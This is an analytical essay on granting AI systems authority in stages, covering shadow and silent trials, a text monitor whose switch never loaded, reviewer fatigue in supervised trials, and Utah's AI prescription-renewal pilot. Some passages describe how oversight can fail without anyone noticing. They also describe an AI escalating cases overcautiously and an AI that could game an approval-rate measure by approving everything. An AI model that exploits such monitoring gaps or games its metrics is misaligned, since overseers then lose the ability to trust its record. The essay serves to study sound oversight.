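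No test started an agent with little authority and expanded that authority step by step as evidence accumulated. The only increase restored authority the agent had held before, so the promotion conditions remain untested. Shajari wrote the scheme, the software and the tests. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't show whether it would detect a change in a real market. They also don't show whether good evidence from a test predicts good behaviour in live trading.

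### Twenty-six days without an alarm

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a working system in which a monitor, rather than an agent that does the work, was promoted from shadow mode. The monitor reads the text that a set of AI agents produces and looks for internal errors that have turned into believable prose. In an earlier incident, the system captured an error page and wrote a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

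The monitor checks each text against five fixed rules. If the text triggers a rule, a language model examines it and must quote its evidence word for word. In shadow mode, the monitor's verdicts appear in a separate part of a daily report. In enforcing mode, the verdicts also lower quality scores and alert a person.

On its first run in shadow mode, a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The field was supposed to repeat, so the false alarm would have come back every day. Wu fixed the rule that same day. The official shadow period began the next day and ran for 26 days without an alarm.

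Wu wrote down the conditions for promoting the monitor before looking at the shadow data. The monitor could have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, and it had to cost almost nothing to run on quiet days. It also had to have either caught at least one real fault or raised no alarms at all, and it qualified by raising none.

If each day carries the same independent chance of a false alarm, 26 days without an alarm show with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 11%. That is useful to whoever would have to answer the alarms. But those days provide almost no evidence about whether the monitor catches real faults, because there may have been none to catch, and an unplugged monitor would also have raised no alarms.

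Wu checked the switch before using it and found that the monitor never loaded the setting, so changing it to "on" would have left the monitor in shadow mode indefinitely. After this was fixed, an audit on the first day of enforcement found that the verdicts arrived too late to affect the scores, although that day's report had labelled them as affecting the scores.

The monitor then raised no alarms in 12 observed days of enforcement. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined instead of claiming 100%. By early October the monitor had logged another 56 daily records without an alarm.

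The best evidence of what it can catch comes from tests on saved examples. The fixed rules caught all six known faults and raised no false alarms on four good texts, but they missed all four faults of kinds Wu had not written rules for. Each known fault got through when Wu switched off the relevant rule, so catching it depended on that rule.

Planting known faults in the live system would have shown whether the whole chain worked, including the switch. If a monitor catches ten out of ten planted faults, its owner can be 95% confident that it catches at least 74% of faults of that kind. Promoting a quiet monitor without such a test was still a reasonable risk, though the same rule would be reckless for an assistant that pays invoices. The monitor's worst likely effect was a nuisance alarm, and changing one setting would undo the promotion.

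### When the reviewer stops checking

In the worked promotion decision, Ivers's corrections fell from 8 per window to 2. The assistant may have improved, or it may have made 8 errors in every window while Ivers, increasingly tired of the task, caught all 8 at first and only 2 by the end. The four correction rates are the same in both cases, so the assistant meets the same conditions and is promoted.

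Weber and Taneja know about this problem. They want firms to monitor whether reviewers are still paying attention, and they recommend planting faulty cases from time to time. But their promotion formula has no place for the result, so the firm has to add one. A rough correction is

estimated error rate = correction rate ÷ share of planted faults caught

If Ivers caught 4 of 16 planted faults, the 4% correction rate implies an error rate of about 16%, more than three times the limit. This estimate is crude because it rests on only 16 planted faults, and it assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, but it would still be enough to stop the promotion.

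| Design | Who may promote | Main evidence | If a reviewer stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A person, once the figures pass | Correction rates, with an optional scorer | Promotion gets easier unless planted faults reveal the problem |
| Shahid and colleagues | People in specified roles, in their example | Logged decisions, overrides, abstentions and incidents | The log records the approvals, but the standard doesn't try to detect careless ones |
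| Khan and Kumar K S | Nobody has to sign if the scorecard meets the gate | Tests and other checks after the last edit | The checks still count, but the prototype can't tell a pass from a failure |
| Shajari | Software applying a policy, which may require a person | Valid and applicable evidence from outside the agent's control | Other sources can compensate if the policy requires them |
| Wu | The developer, under conditions fixed in advance | No recurring false alarms, and low cost | The fixed conditions limit wishful thinking, but a broken monitor can meet them |

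A reviewer's carelessness can be easier to notice in shadow mode than in a supervised trial. In a supervised trial, if Ivers approves everything without reading it, the assistant's correction rate falls to zero. In shadow mode, if Ivers pays every invoice in full without reading it, each invoice that the assistant rightly queries creates a disagreement that gives somebody a reason to look. This protection fails if the assistant would also pay every invoice in full.

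Hiding the assistant's answer on a random share of invoices during the supervised trial can reveal growing reliance, so it would also test the correction rate. If Ivers corrects 4% of the invoices where the answer is visible but disagrees on 15% of those where it is hidden, the manager shouldn't sign until somebody has found out whether Ivers or the assistant was right.

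## Silent trials of AI in hospitals

Hospitals have published the results of silent trials for about a decade, whereas almost nobody has tested the promotion rules for software agents. A hospital that buys a model built on other hospitals' data is a new user in the same sense as Ivers, because it has its own patients, scanners and record-keeping. Two of the trials below apparently took place at the hospital that had developed the model, and performance still fell.

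### A kidney model in Toronto

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In some infants it goes away without treatment, while others need surgery. Doctors usually find out which infants need surgery by repeating ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, sometimes adding tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery, so that fewer infants would need the extra tests.

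In *The silent trial*, the team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held back a random fifth for testing. On that fifth, the model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded which patients had surgery. On 523 new scans from 150 patients, the AUC was 0.50. At the cut-off the team had chosen to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, the model flagged every scan, including the 387 of kidneys that weren't obstructed.

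The team had three suspects. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. And the training images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. The team tried correcting for each difference:

| Change | AUC in the first silent trial | Unobstructed kidneys correctly cleared |
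|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0% |
| Give the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 | 0% |
| The same, with age blanked out | 0.57 | 0.5% |
| The same, with side blanked out | 0.54 | 0.5% |
| Save the images as JPEGs, and give age and side | 0.85 | 32% |
| Save the images as JPEGs, without age or side | 0.84 | 26% |

The file format explains almost all of the fall. The team had already cropped and normalised the new images in the same way as the old ones, but the model's performance recovered only when they also saved the images as JPEGs and reloaded them.

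The team then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.91. This is better evidence than the earlier 0.85, because the team had found the JPEG fix by experimenting on the first trial's data.

The AUC recovered fully in the second silent trial, but the model's specificity at its cut-off did not. It correctly identified 54% of the unobstructed kidneys, down from 69% in the original test. It flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and wrongly flagged about 293 others, or four false alarms for every correct flag. Using the model could still spare many infants an invasive test, but a hospital that looked only at the AUC would overestimate its performance.

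Even these results are less certain than they look. Many scans came from the same children, so the 711 results are not independent. The team also counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so the model may have learned some of the surgeons' habits as well as the signs of disease.

The original test could not have exposed the format problem, however many scans it included, because the held-back images were the same kind of file as the training images. A test on old scans taken straight from the hospital's systems might have exposed it, because the model would have received the images in the form the clinic produced. The project also provided information that no archive holds. It showed that untrained users could get a prediction in under a minute, and a survey showed what families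 wanted to know.

In live use, staff would probably have noticed within days that the model was flagging every kidney. The silent trial revealed the problem before anyone had to explain those flags to parents. A drop from 69% to 54% is much harder to notice on a busy ward and might continue for years.

### What 75 trials measured

Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues screened 891 articles and identified 75 silent trials for *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in early 2026. The vast majority of the trials reported technical measures such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked the AI's output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Researchers also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the tool or what patients thought of it.

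In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov criticises some of the trials for using measures with no clinical use and others for doing the bare minimum. The differences in reporting also make it hard to tell how often models fail their silent trials. Failures are probably more common than published papers suggest, since a team that abandons a model has little reason to write about it. Melissa McCradden, a co-author who previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial there the "algorithm graveyard" in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*.

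McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international effort to write the missing guidance on silent trials. According to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the group plans to study current practice, survey experts to develop practical guidance, and produce material for hospitals and patients. The group prefers to call them "translational trials" and wants them to cover staff behaviour, costs, law and the environment as well as accuracy. It was still developing the guidance in February 2026. McCradden would like silent trials to eventually be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

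A longer checklist would help with the omissions that Tikhomirov's team found, but it would make each trial more expensive, and a small hospital might skip the trial as a result. It would make sense for the guidance to require a short core of items, including confirmed outcomes for a sample of patients, and let the rest depend on the risk.

### Two recent falls in performance

In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in hospital for more than three days. They trained it on records from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London and ran it there silently for six months. Its accuracy fell from 88% in earlier tests to 78% in the silent trial.

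The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% in the tests to 22% in the silent trial, though the researchers call the two sets of results consistent. A change in the mix of long and short stays can't explain the increase, because the model got worse at recognising both, with its accuracy falling from 79% to 70% for short stays and from 91% to 82% for long stays.

The other fall in performance involved an agent system built on a large language model. It reads cancer patients' notes to find side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of real side effects the system found with the share of its reports that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.92 for current side effects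 on older notes, but 0.72 on notes that arrived during a three-month silent trial.

These scores are not strictly comparable, because the silent-trial score also covers whether clinicians blamed the drug in their notes and how certain they were. But the system had scored at least 0.92 on both in the older notes, so most of the fall is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to changes in how clinicians wrote their notes and in the mix of cases.

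| Silent trial | Length | Cases | Earlier result | Silent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant kidneys, Toronto (first trial) | 5 months | 523 scans | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.50 |
| Length of stay, London | 6 months | 1,052 admissions | 88% accuracy | 78% accuracy |
| Immunotherapy side effects, US | 3 months | 884 notes | F1 0.92 | F1 0.72 |

Three trials are too few to estimate the typical drop in accuracy, and researchers may be more likely to report large drops. Still, a hospital would be unwise to assume that a model will be as accurate as its vendor advertises.

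### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A silent trial can also help a hospital decide how to set up a product. In England, GPs send patients with possible signs of lung cancer for a chest X-ray, and the results can wait in a long queue. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial AI that looks for 124 findings on an X-ray. The hospital has to choose which findings should move an X-ray up the queue.

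They ran the AI in shadow mode at seven NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals) in June and July 2024, on 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs. They also ran it on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They then compared three lists of findings (the daily figures follow from their totals):

| Findings on the list | Older cancers flagged | New X-rays moved up the queue | Number per day |
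|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 25 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 50 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 87 |

A group of clinicians chose the list of 32. Using all 41 would have moved another 2,247 X-rays up the queue over the two months and sped up the diagnosis of about two more cancers. Shadow mode works very well for this kind of question. It gave seven trusts a rough estimate of how many urgent X-rays to expect, without making any patient wait longer.

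The study is weaker on whether the AI detects cancer. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had it. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, based on earlier studies and audits, and took the 95.9% detection rate from the older X-rays. They included an older X-ray only if the original report had noted an abnormality that needed follow-up, so the AI may do much worse on cancers that radiologists miss.

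The study's most impressive figure is that 99.95% of the X-rays the AI left in the normal queue would be free of detectable cancer. But if only 1% of patients have a detectable cancer, an AI that never flagged anything would score 99%. The clinicians also chose their list using the same X-rays the researchers then used to measure it, which tends to inflate the result. The authors included staff from the AI's supplier and from the company whose platform ran it.

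The trusts could fill the main gap by linking the 13,802 X-rays to the regional cancer registry a year or two later, if they had kept a secure way to match the records. The researchers had already used that registry to find the older cases. The headline results pool all seven trusts, so they don't show whether the AI would give any one trust more urgent cases than it can handle. Each trust is a separate new user and should check its own results before turning the AI on.

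### When only the AI has noticed

Suppose the AI in a silent trial flags a mass in a patient's lung that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. The patient goes home, and nobody treating them can see the warning in the log. The researchers then have to decide whether to tell someone.

Bramley and colleagues largely avoided this problem by anonymising the data and reviewing the results afterwards. This protects patients' privacy and keeps the trial silent, but it also means that if the AI found a cancer everyone else had missed, nobody could help the patient.

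The case for a duty to act is strongest when the AI is known to be reliable. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, which discusses AI for suicide prevention, argues that a reliable prediction may count as foreseeable risk, which clinicians are expected to respond to. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues asked a panel of 14 experts about a live trial in which AI screens children with diabetes for eye disease. One expert thought it debatable whether researchers could "just sit back and watch" which children saw a specialist after a positive result, instead of booking the missing appointments themselves.

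A hospital runs a silent trial because it doesn't yet know whether the AI works there, whereas the eye-screening AI had already been through review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That uncertainty is a reason to withhold results, although withholding them seems harder to defend when the patient doesn't know there is a result. If the Toronto team had relayed every warning in their first trial, they would have raised the prospect of surgery for hundreds of kidneys that didn't need it. Even in Manchester, on the study's own assumptions, only about one in 23 flagged X-rays would show a cancer.

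Always passing on the AI's warnings would therefore do harm, but so would never passing them on. Before the trial starts, the hospital could list a few findings that are immediately dangerous and that a second clinician can confirm by looking at the image. Once the treating clinician's report is in the log, someone outside the care team would check any listed finding that the AI flagged and the report left out, and phone the ward if it is real. The trial could still compare the AI with the clinician, because both decisions would already be on record. It would lose only the chance to see what would have happened to that patient without the call, and that information does not justify leaving the patient at risk.

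This works less well for predictions that nobody can confirm by looking. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues designed a silent trial of an AI that estimates how likely a child in intensive care is to deteriorate (*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, 2022). Trainee doctors who are not responsible for the child's care visit the bedside, record their own estimate and only then see the AI's. A trainee can't confirm an alarming estimate by looking if the child seems fine, and should alert the care team to a child who looks ill regardless of the AI's estimate.

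### Whether patients must consent

Ethics boards generally treat silent trials as low risk. The board for the intensive-care trial waived the requirement for patient consent because patients' care would not change and the unit lacked the research staff to ask every family. The Manchester trusts classed their study as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethical approval. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent stage typically qualifies for a faster form of ethical review. The board must still decide whether the AI counts as a medical device and require checks for bias between patient groups.

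Asking everyone for consent could also bias the results, since the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* gives this as one reason four South Korean hospitals waived consent for a trial in which clinicians do see the AI's recommendations. The hospitals also argued that the risk was minimal because clinicians were free to ignore the AI.

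Telling patients about a trial is less demanding than asking their permission. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when a trial uses their data and may influence clinical decisions. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to disclose the use of AI in care, partly because disclosure could help people avoid accountability for misusing it. Neither argument settles whether patients should be told about a silent trial, because the AI in such a trial shouldn't influence anyone's decisions.

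The Toronto team surveyed 44 patients and families, and 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. A notice in the waiting room would answer some of those worries at almost no cost, so hospitals should post one. Requiring individual consent is harder to justify when the AI can't affect treatment and the hospital protects the data.

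The intensive-care board granted the waiver on the basis that care would not change, but phoning the ward with an urgent warning changes care for at least one patient. The hospital should therefore show the board its plan for urgent warnings when it applies for the waiver.

### What takes a live trial

A hospital can use a silent trial to test an AI's accuracy, inputs and number of alerts. McCradden and colleagues note that the hospital can also use it to choose the cut-off for classing a patient as high-risk and to check whether the AI is fair to local groups. The trial can't show whether patients do better when clinicians see the AI's output, or whether clinicians come to rely on it too much.

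Those results can differ from the silent ones in either direction. After their disappointing silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues gave 17 research staff notes to review, some with the AI's help and some without. The AI's help cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four, and staff more often got every label on a note right. So a system with a mediocre silent score can still be useful to people who check its work.

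With the AI's help, the staff also agreed with one another far more about how severe a current side effect was, but their overall accuracy on severity barely changed. Of the 14 people whose accuracy differed between the two conditions, 8 did better with the AI and 6 did worse. They may have agreed more only because they were all looking at the same suggestion.

Evidence from emergency departments is similar. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, describes tools that performed worse in prospective tests than on past data but were still linked to lower mortality among high-risk patients.

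Clear cases of a model passing its silent trial and then disappointing in live use are hard to find. That is not very reassuring, because researchers seldom follow these tools after release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performed or was managed after development, and not all of those covered live use. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 FDA-authorised AI medical devices for clinical effectiveness.

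One well-known failure is a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals deployed, made by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. A silent trial at that centre could have produced all three figures before anyone received an alert.

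Live accuracy can also be misleading, because a useful AI changes the outcomes it predicts. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* warns that such a model can seem to get worse while working as well as ever. For example, suppose an AI flags 200 patients, 80 of whom will deteriorate unless clinicians respond to the alerts (invented figures). In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the alerts, and 40% of them prove correct. If clinicians do see the alerts and prevent 40 of the 80 from deteriorating, the share that appears correct falls to 20%. A hospital that judged the AI on that figure might switch it off, even though the figure fell because the alerts had helped patients.

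Silent trials have a milder form of this problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that some apparent false alarms may be patients whom clinicians noticed and treated without the AI's help.

Silent trials are also short, and hospitals change. In *Validation is not enough*, researchers followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody altered the models or their cut-offs in that time, so the researchers attributed the changes they saw to the systems' working conditions. A three-month silent trial can't show how a new scanner or a new way of writing notes will affect an AI in its second year.

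To find out whether an AI helps patients, a hospital needs to compare patients whose clinicians see its output with similar patients whose clinicians don't. The South Korean trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients switch to the AI at different times, in random order. Groups that haven't switched yet serve as the comparison, and every group eventually gets the AI. A hospital that isn't ready for that can start with a supervised trial, as Utah does in the early stages of its prescription programme.

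## Utah's staged authorisation of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by chatting with an AI made by Doctronic, a health technology company. The AI's authority depends on how many patients' cases physicians have reviewed. In the first phase, a physician has to approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is a supervised trial rather than shadow mode, because patients get the medicine once the renewal is approved.

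The patient first proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a service that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and any changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

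The pilot had no shadow stage. In its proposal, Doctronic instead cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task type from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so the study is only modest evidence about renewals.

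### The three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The office can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and in this agreement it waived the rules that stop an unlicensed AI from authorising renewals.

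| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

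Phases two and three both give the AI full authorisation, since its decisions take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The two phases differ in how many decisions a physician checks later.

The agreement requires physician review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with no separate count for each drug class. Medical Economics (2026) and a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, instead report that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class.

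Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients in that phase. The 10% figure probably applies to phase three. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the requirement may have changed, but in April 2026 state officials still described phase two as involving a review soon after each prescription.

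The agreement counts patients rather than renewals, so someone who renews three drugs adds three decisions to the record but only one patient to the count. Doctronic reports that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

It also sets no pass marks. An AI could reach 250 patients with 95% agreement or with 60%, and officials would have to decide whether that was good enough. An AI could score best on one of the measures, the share of requests it approves, by approving everything. But the company must report agreement rates separately for approvals and denials, so easy approvals can't hide bad denials.

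### The first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that when the first physician didn't accept a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as lab results. A second physician then looked at the case. For every 1,000 cases, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

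| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second would renew | 43 |
| | Neither would renew on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | The physician agreed | 193 |
| | The physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals (655 of 720), which indicates how often a renewal would go through without further work. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% (698 of 720), but this is a much easier test because agreement from either physician was enough.

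A second opinion on disputed cases can only raise the figure. If two physicians each accepted 91% of renewals and their objections were unrelated, 99.2% of renewals would be accepted by at least one of them, even if every objection were right. Adding a third physician would probably raise the figure again without any improvement in the AI.

The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so many of the first physician's objections may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the second physician reviewed only disputed cases, so couldn't catch a renewal that the first physician had wrongly approved.

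The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but their employer needs good figures to reach the next phase. They also saw the AI's recommendation and relied on the information it had collected. If the AI did not ask someone on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician might not know to ask. Their agreement with the AI is therefore weaker evidence than independent decisions would be, and even independent agreement would not prove that the AI was correct.

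According to Fierce Healthcare, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases the AI had escalated too cautiously. Patients would benefit, since 87 cases in every 1,000 apparently didn't need escalating. But a more permissive AI might also approve some of the 193 that did. After any such change, the company should rerun the AI on the stored cases and have physicians check every new approval. The state seems less eager to reduce overcaution, and TechTarget quotes it as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

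### Progress after seven months

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The month before, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) had reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot may not yet have reached 250 patients, or the state may have been treating that number as a minimum. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and permits one extension of up to 12 more months, which the pilot would need to continue past October 2026.

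About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company has to report only the harms it knows about, and a patient who has a stomach bleed two months later may never think to tell the company. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

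The state has begun an independent evaluation that includes checking the company's data. The evaluation would be most useful if outside physicians judged a random sample of cases, including ones the first physician had approved, without seeing the earlier decisions. They would also need information from outside the chat, such as recent lab results, to find out what the AI had failed to ask.

### The medical board's objection

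The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

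The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the company had to demonstrate safety before each new phase. The state also offered to review the agreement rates with the board. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but the board's argument applies more strongly to phases two and three, when patients could receive a drug before a physician had reviewed the case.

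In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence that they were safe and effective. It argued that agreement rates alone couldn't establish this and that evaluators should also look for missed problems and wrong denials. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes doctors working through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists issuing emergency refills from dispensing records alone. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Requiring a full medical record would therefore exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The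 memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

Those are good reasons to compare the AI with current care rather than perfect care. But according to the memo, a missing medical history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The memo recommended encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and recording their reasons if they declined. About three months into the pilot, the state also had no robust evidence that it was improving access or health, because the state had left most of those measurements for later phases.

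### Removing drugs and adding checks

The pilot started with a list of about 190 drugs. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, among others. Clinical experts had several riskier drugs removed before the launch.

After doctors raised more concerns, the May memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and other drugs of that type. The state's later slides report that one drug was removed but don't name it. Flecainide seems the most likely candidate.

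For other drugs, the memo proposed extra checks instead of removal:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician; a physician visit at about 90 days, then a review twice a year with current lab results |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A physician visit at 60 days, then every quarter |
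| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

Unlike the count of 250, these conditions treat drugs differently according to the harm an error could do. They also apply from the first patient, before anyone has collected enough cases to estimate an error rate. The memo also proposed that Doctronic delete the clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Liability would give the company more reason to prevent errors.

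### What 250 patients can support

Suppose a serious error means a renewal that could put someone in hospital. With one decision per patient, 250 cases without such an error would still leave a rate of up to 1.2% plausible. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the reviewers would probably never see one:

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
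|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 29% |

Even these limits assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double.

The evidence for any single drug class is much weaker. If one patient in 20 takes a blood thinner (an invented share), the first 250 patients would include about 12 who do. Even with no serious errors in those 12 cases, a serious error rate of up to 22% would remain plausible. By the end of phase two there would be about 62 such patients, and if there were still no serious errors, the upper limit would be 4.7%, which is far too high for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

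Counting 250 renewals in each class, as the press reports described, would be better but slow. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so physicians would have to review at least 2,250 renewals. Even then, the limit for blood thinners would be 1.2%.

After 250 patients, the AI moves only to phase two, in which a physician still reviews every decision. If that review happens within a day, someone can phone a patient who shouldn't be taking a drug before they have taken many doses. For most drugs on the list, 250 patients with few serious disagreements is a reasonable basis for moving to phase two. But the agreement needs to set a deadline for the review, which it currently doesn't do.

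The move to phase three is harder to justify. If the AI renewed 100 prescriptions a month (another invented figure), a 5–10% sample would cover five to ten of them. If one in 20 were for a blood thinner, most monthly samples would include none. Utah could let the AI renew antihistamines and eye drops with this sampling while physicians continue to approve every blood-thinner prescription before it is renewed. It could reconsider once enough blood-thinner cases have accumulated, but a rule that keeps a physician involved indefinitely would also be sensible.

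### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah extended AI prescribing to first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI can write them for acne under three stages of physician review. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (WBAP, 2026) adds that doctors must still review every case. If they do so before the patient receives the prescription, this is also a supervised trial.

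ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor care plans. The state had about 40 more proposals to consider when it prepared its slides for the board.

A first prescription is a new task type. In a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm. The AI has to spot what has changed. For a first prescription, it also has to decide, for example, whether a rash is acne and which treatment is safe for the patient. Doctronic's 91% figure is almost no evidence of how well an AI makes those decisions, and Nolla's AI is a different product.

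Nolla's task would suit shadow mode. Patients would answer the AI's questions and then see a clinician as usual, and evaluators could find out what the clinician learned that the AI never asked about. Doctronic could do the same with blood thinners, using patients who were already going to see their doctor for a renewal.

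## Re-evaluating an AI after its permissions are reduced

When Utah took a drug off Doctronic's list, the AI stopped renewing it and so no longer produced results that might justify putting it back. Any organisation that reduces an AI's permissions has this problem. Suppose Ivers's firm let the invoice assistant make payments on its own for a year, then withdrew that permission in June after several wrong payments. Ivers now pays every invoice. Even if the vendor fixes the fault in July, the assistant could stay restricted indefinitely because the firm has no evidence that the fix worked.

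Shadow mode starts to rebuild part of the assistant's record. The new record won't include suppliers' replies or the results of payments that only the assistant would have made. But wrong amounts caused this demotion, and shadow mode is good at catching those.

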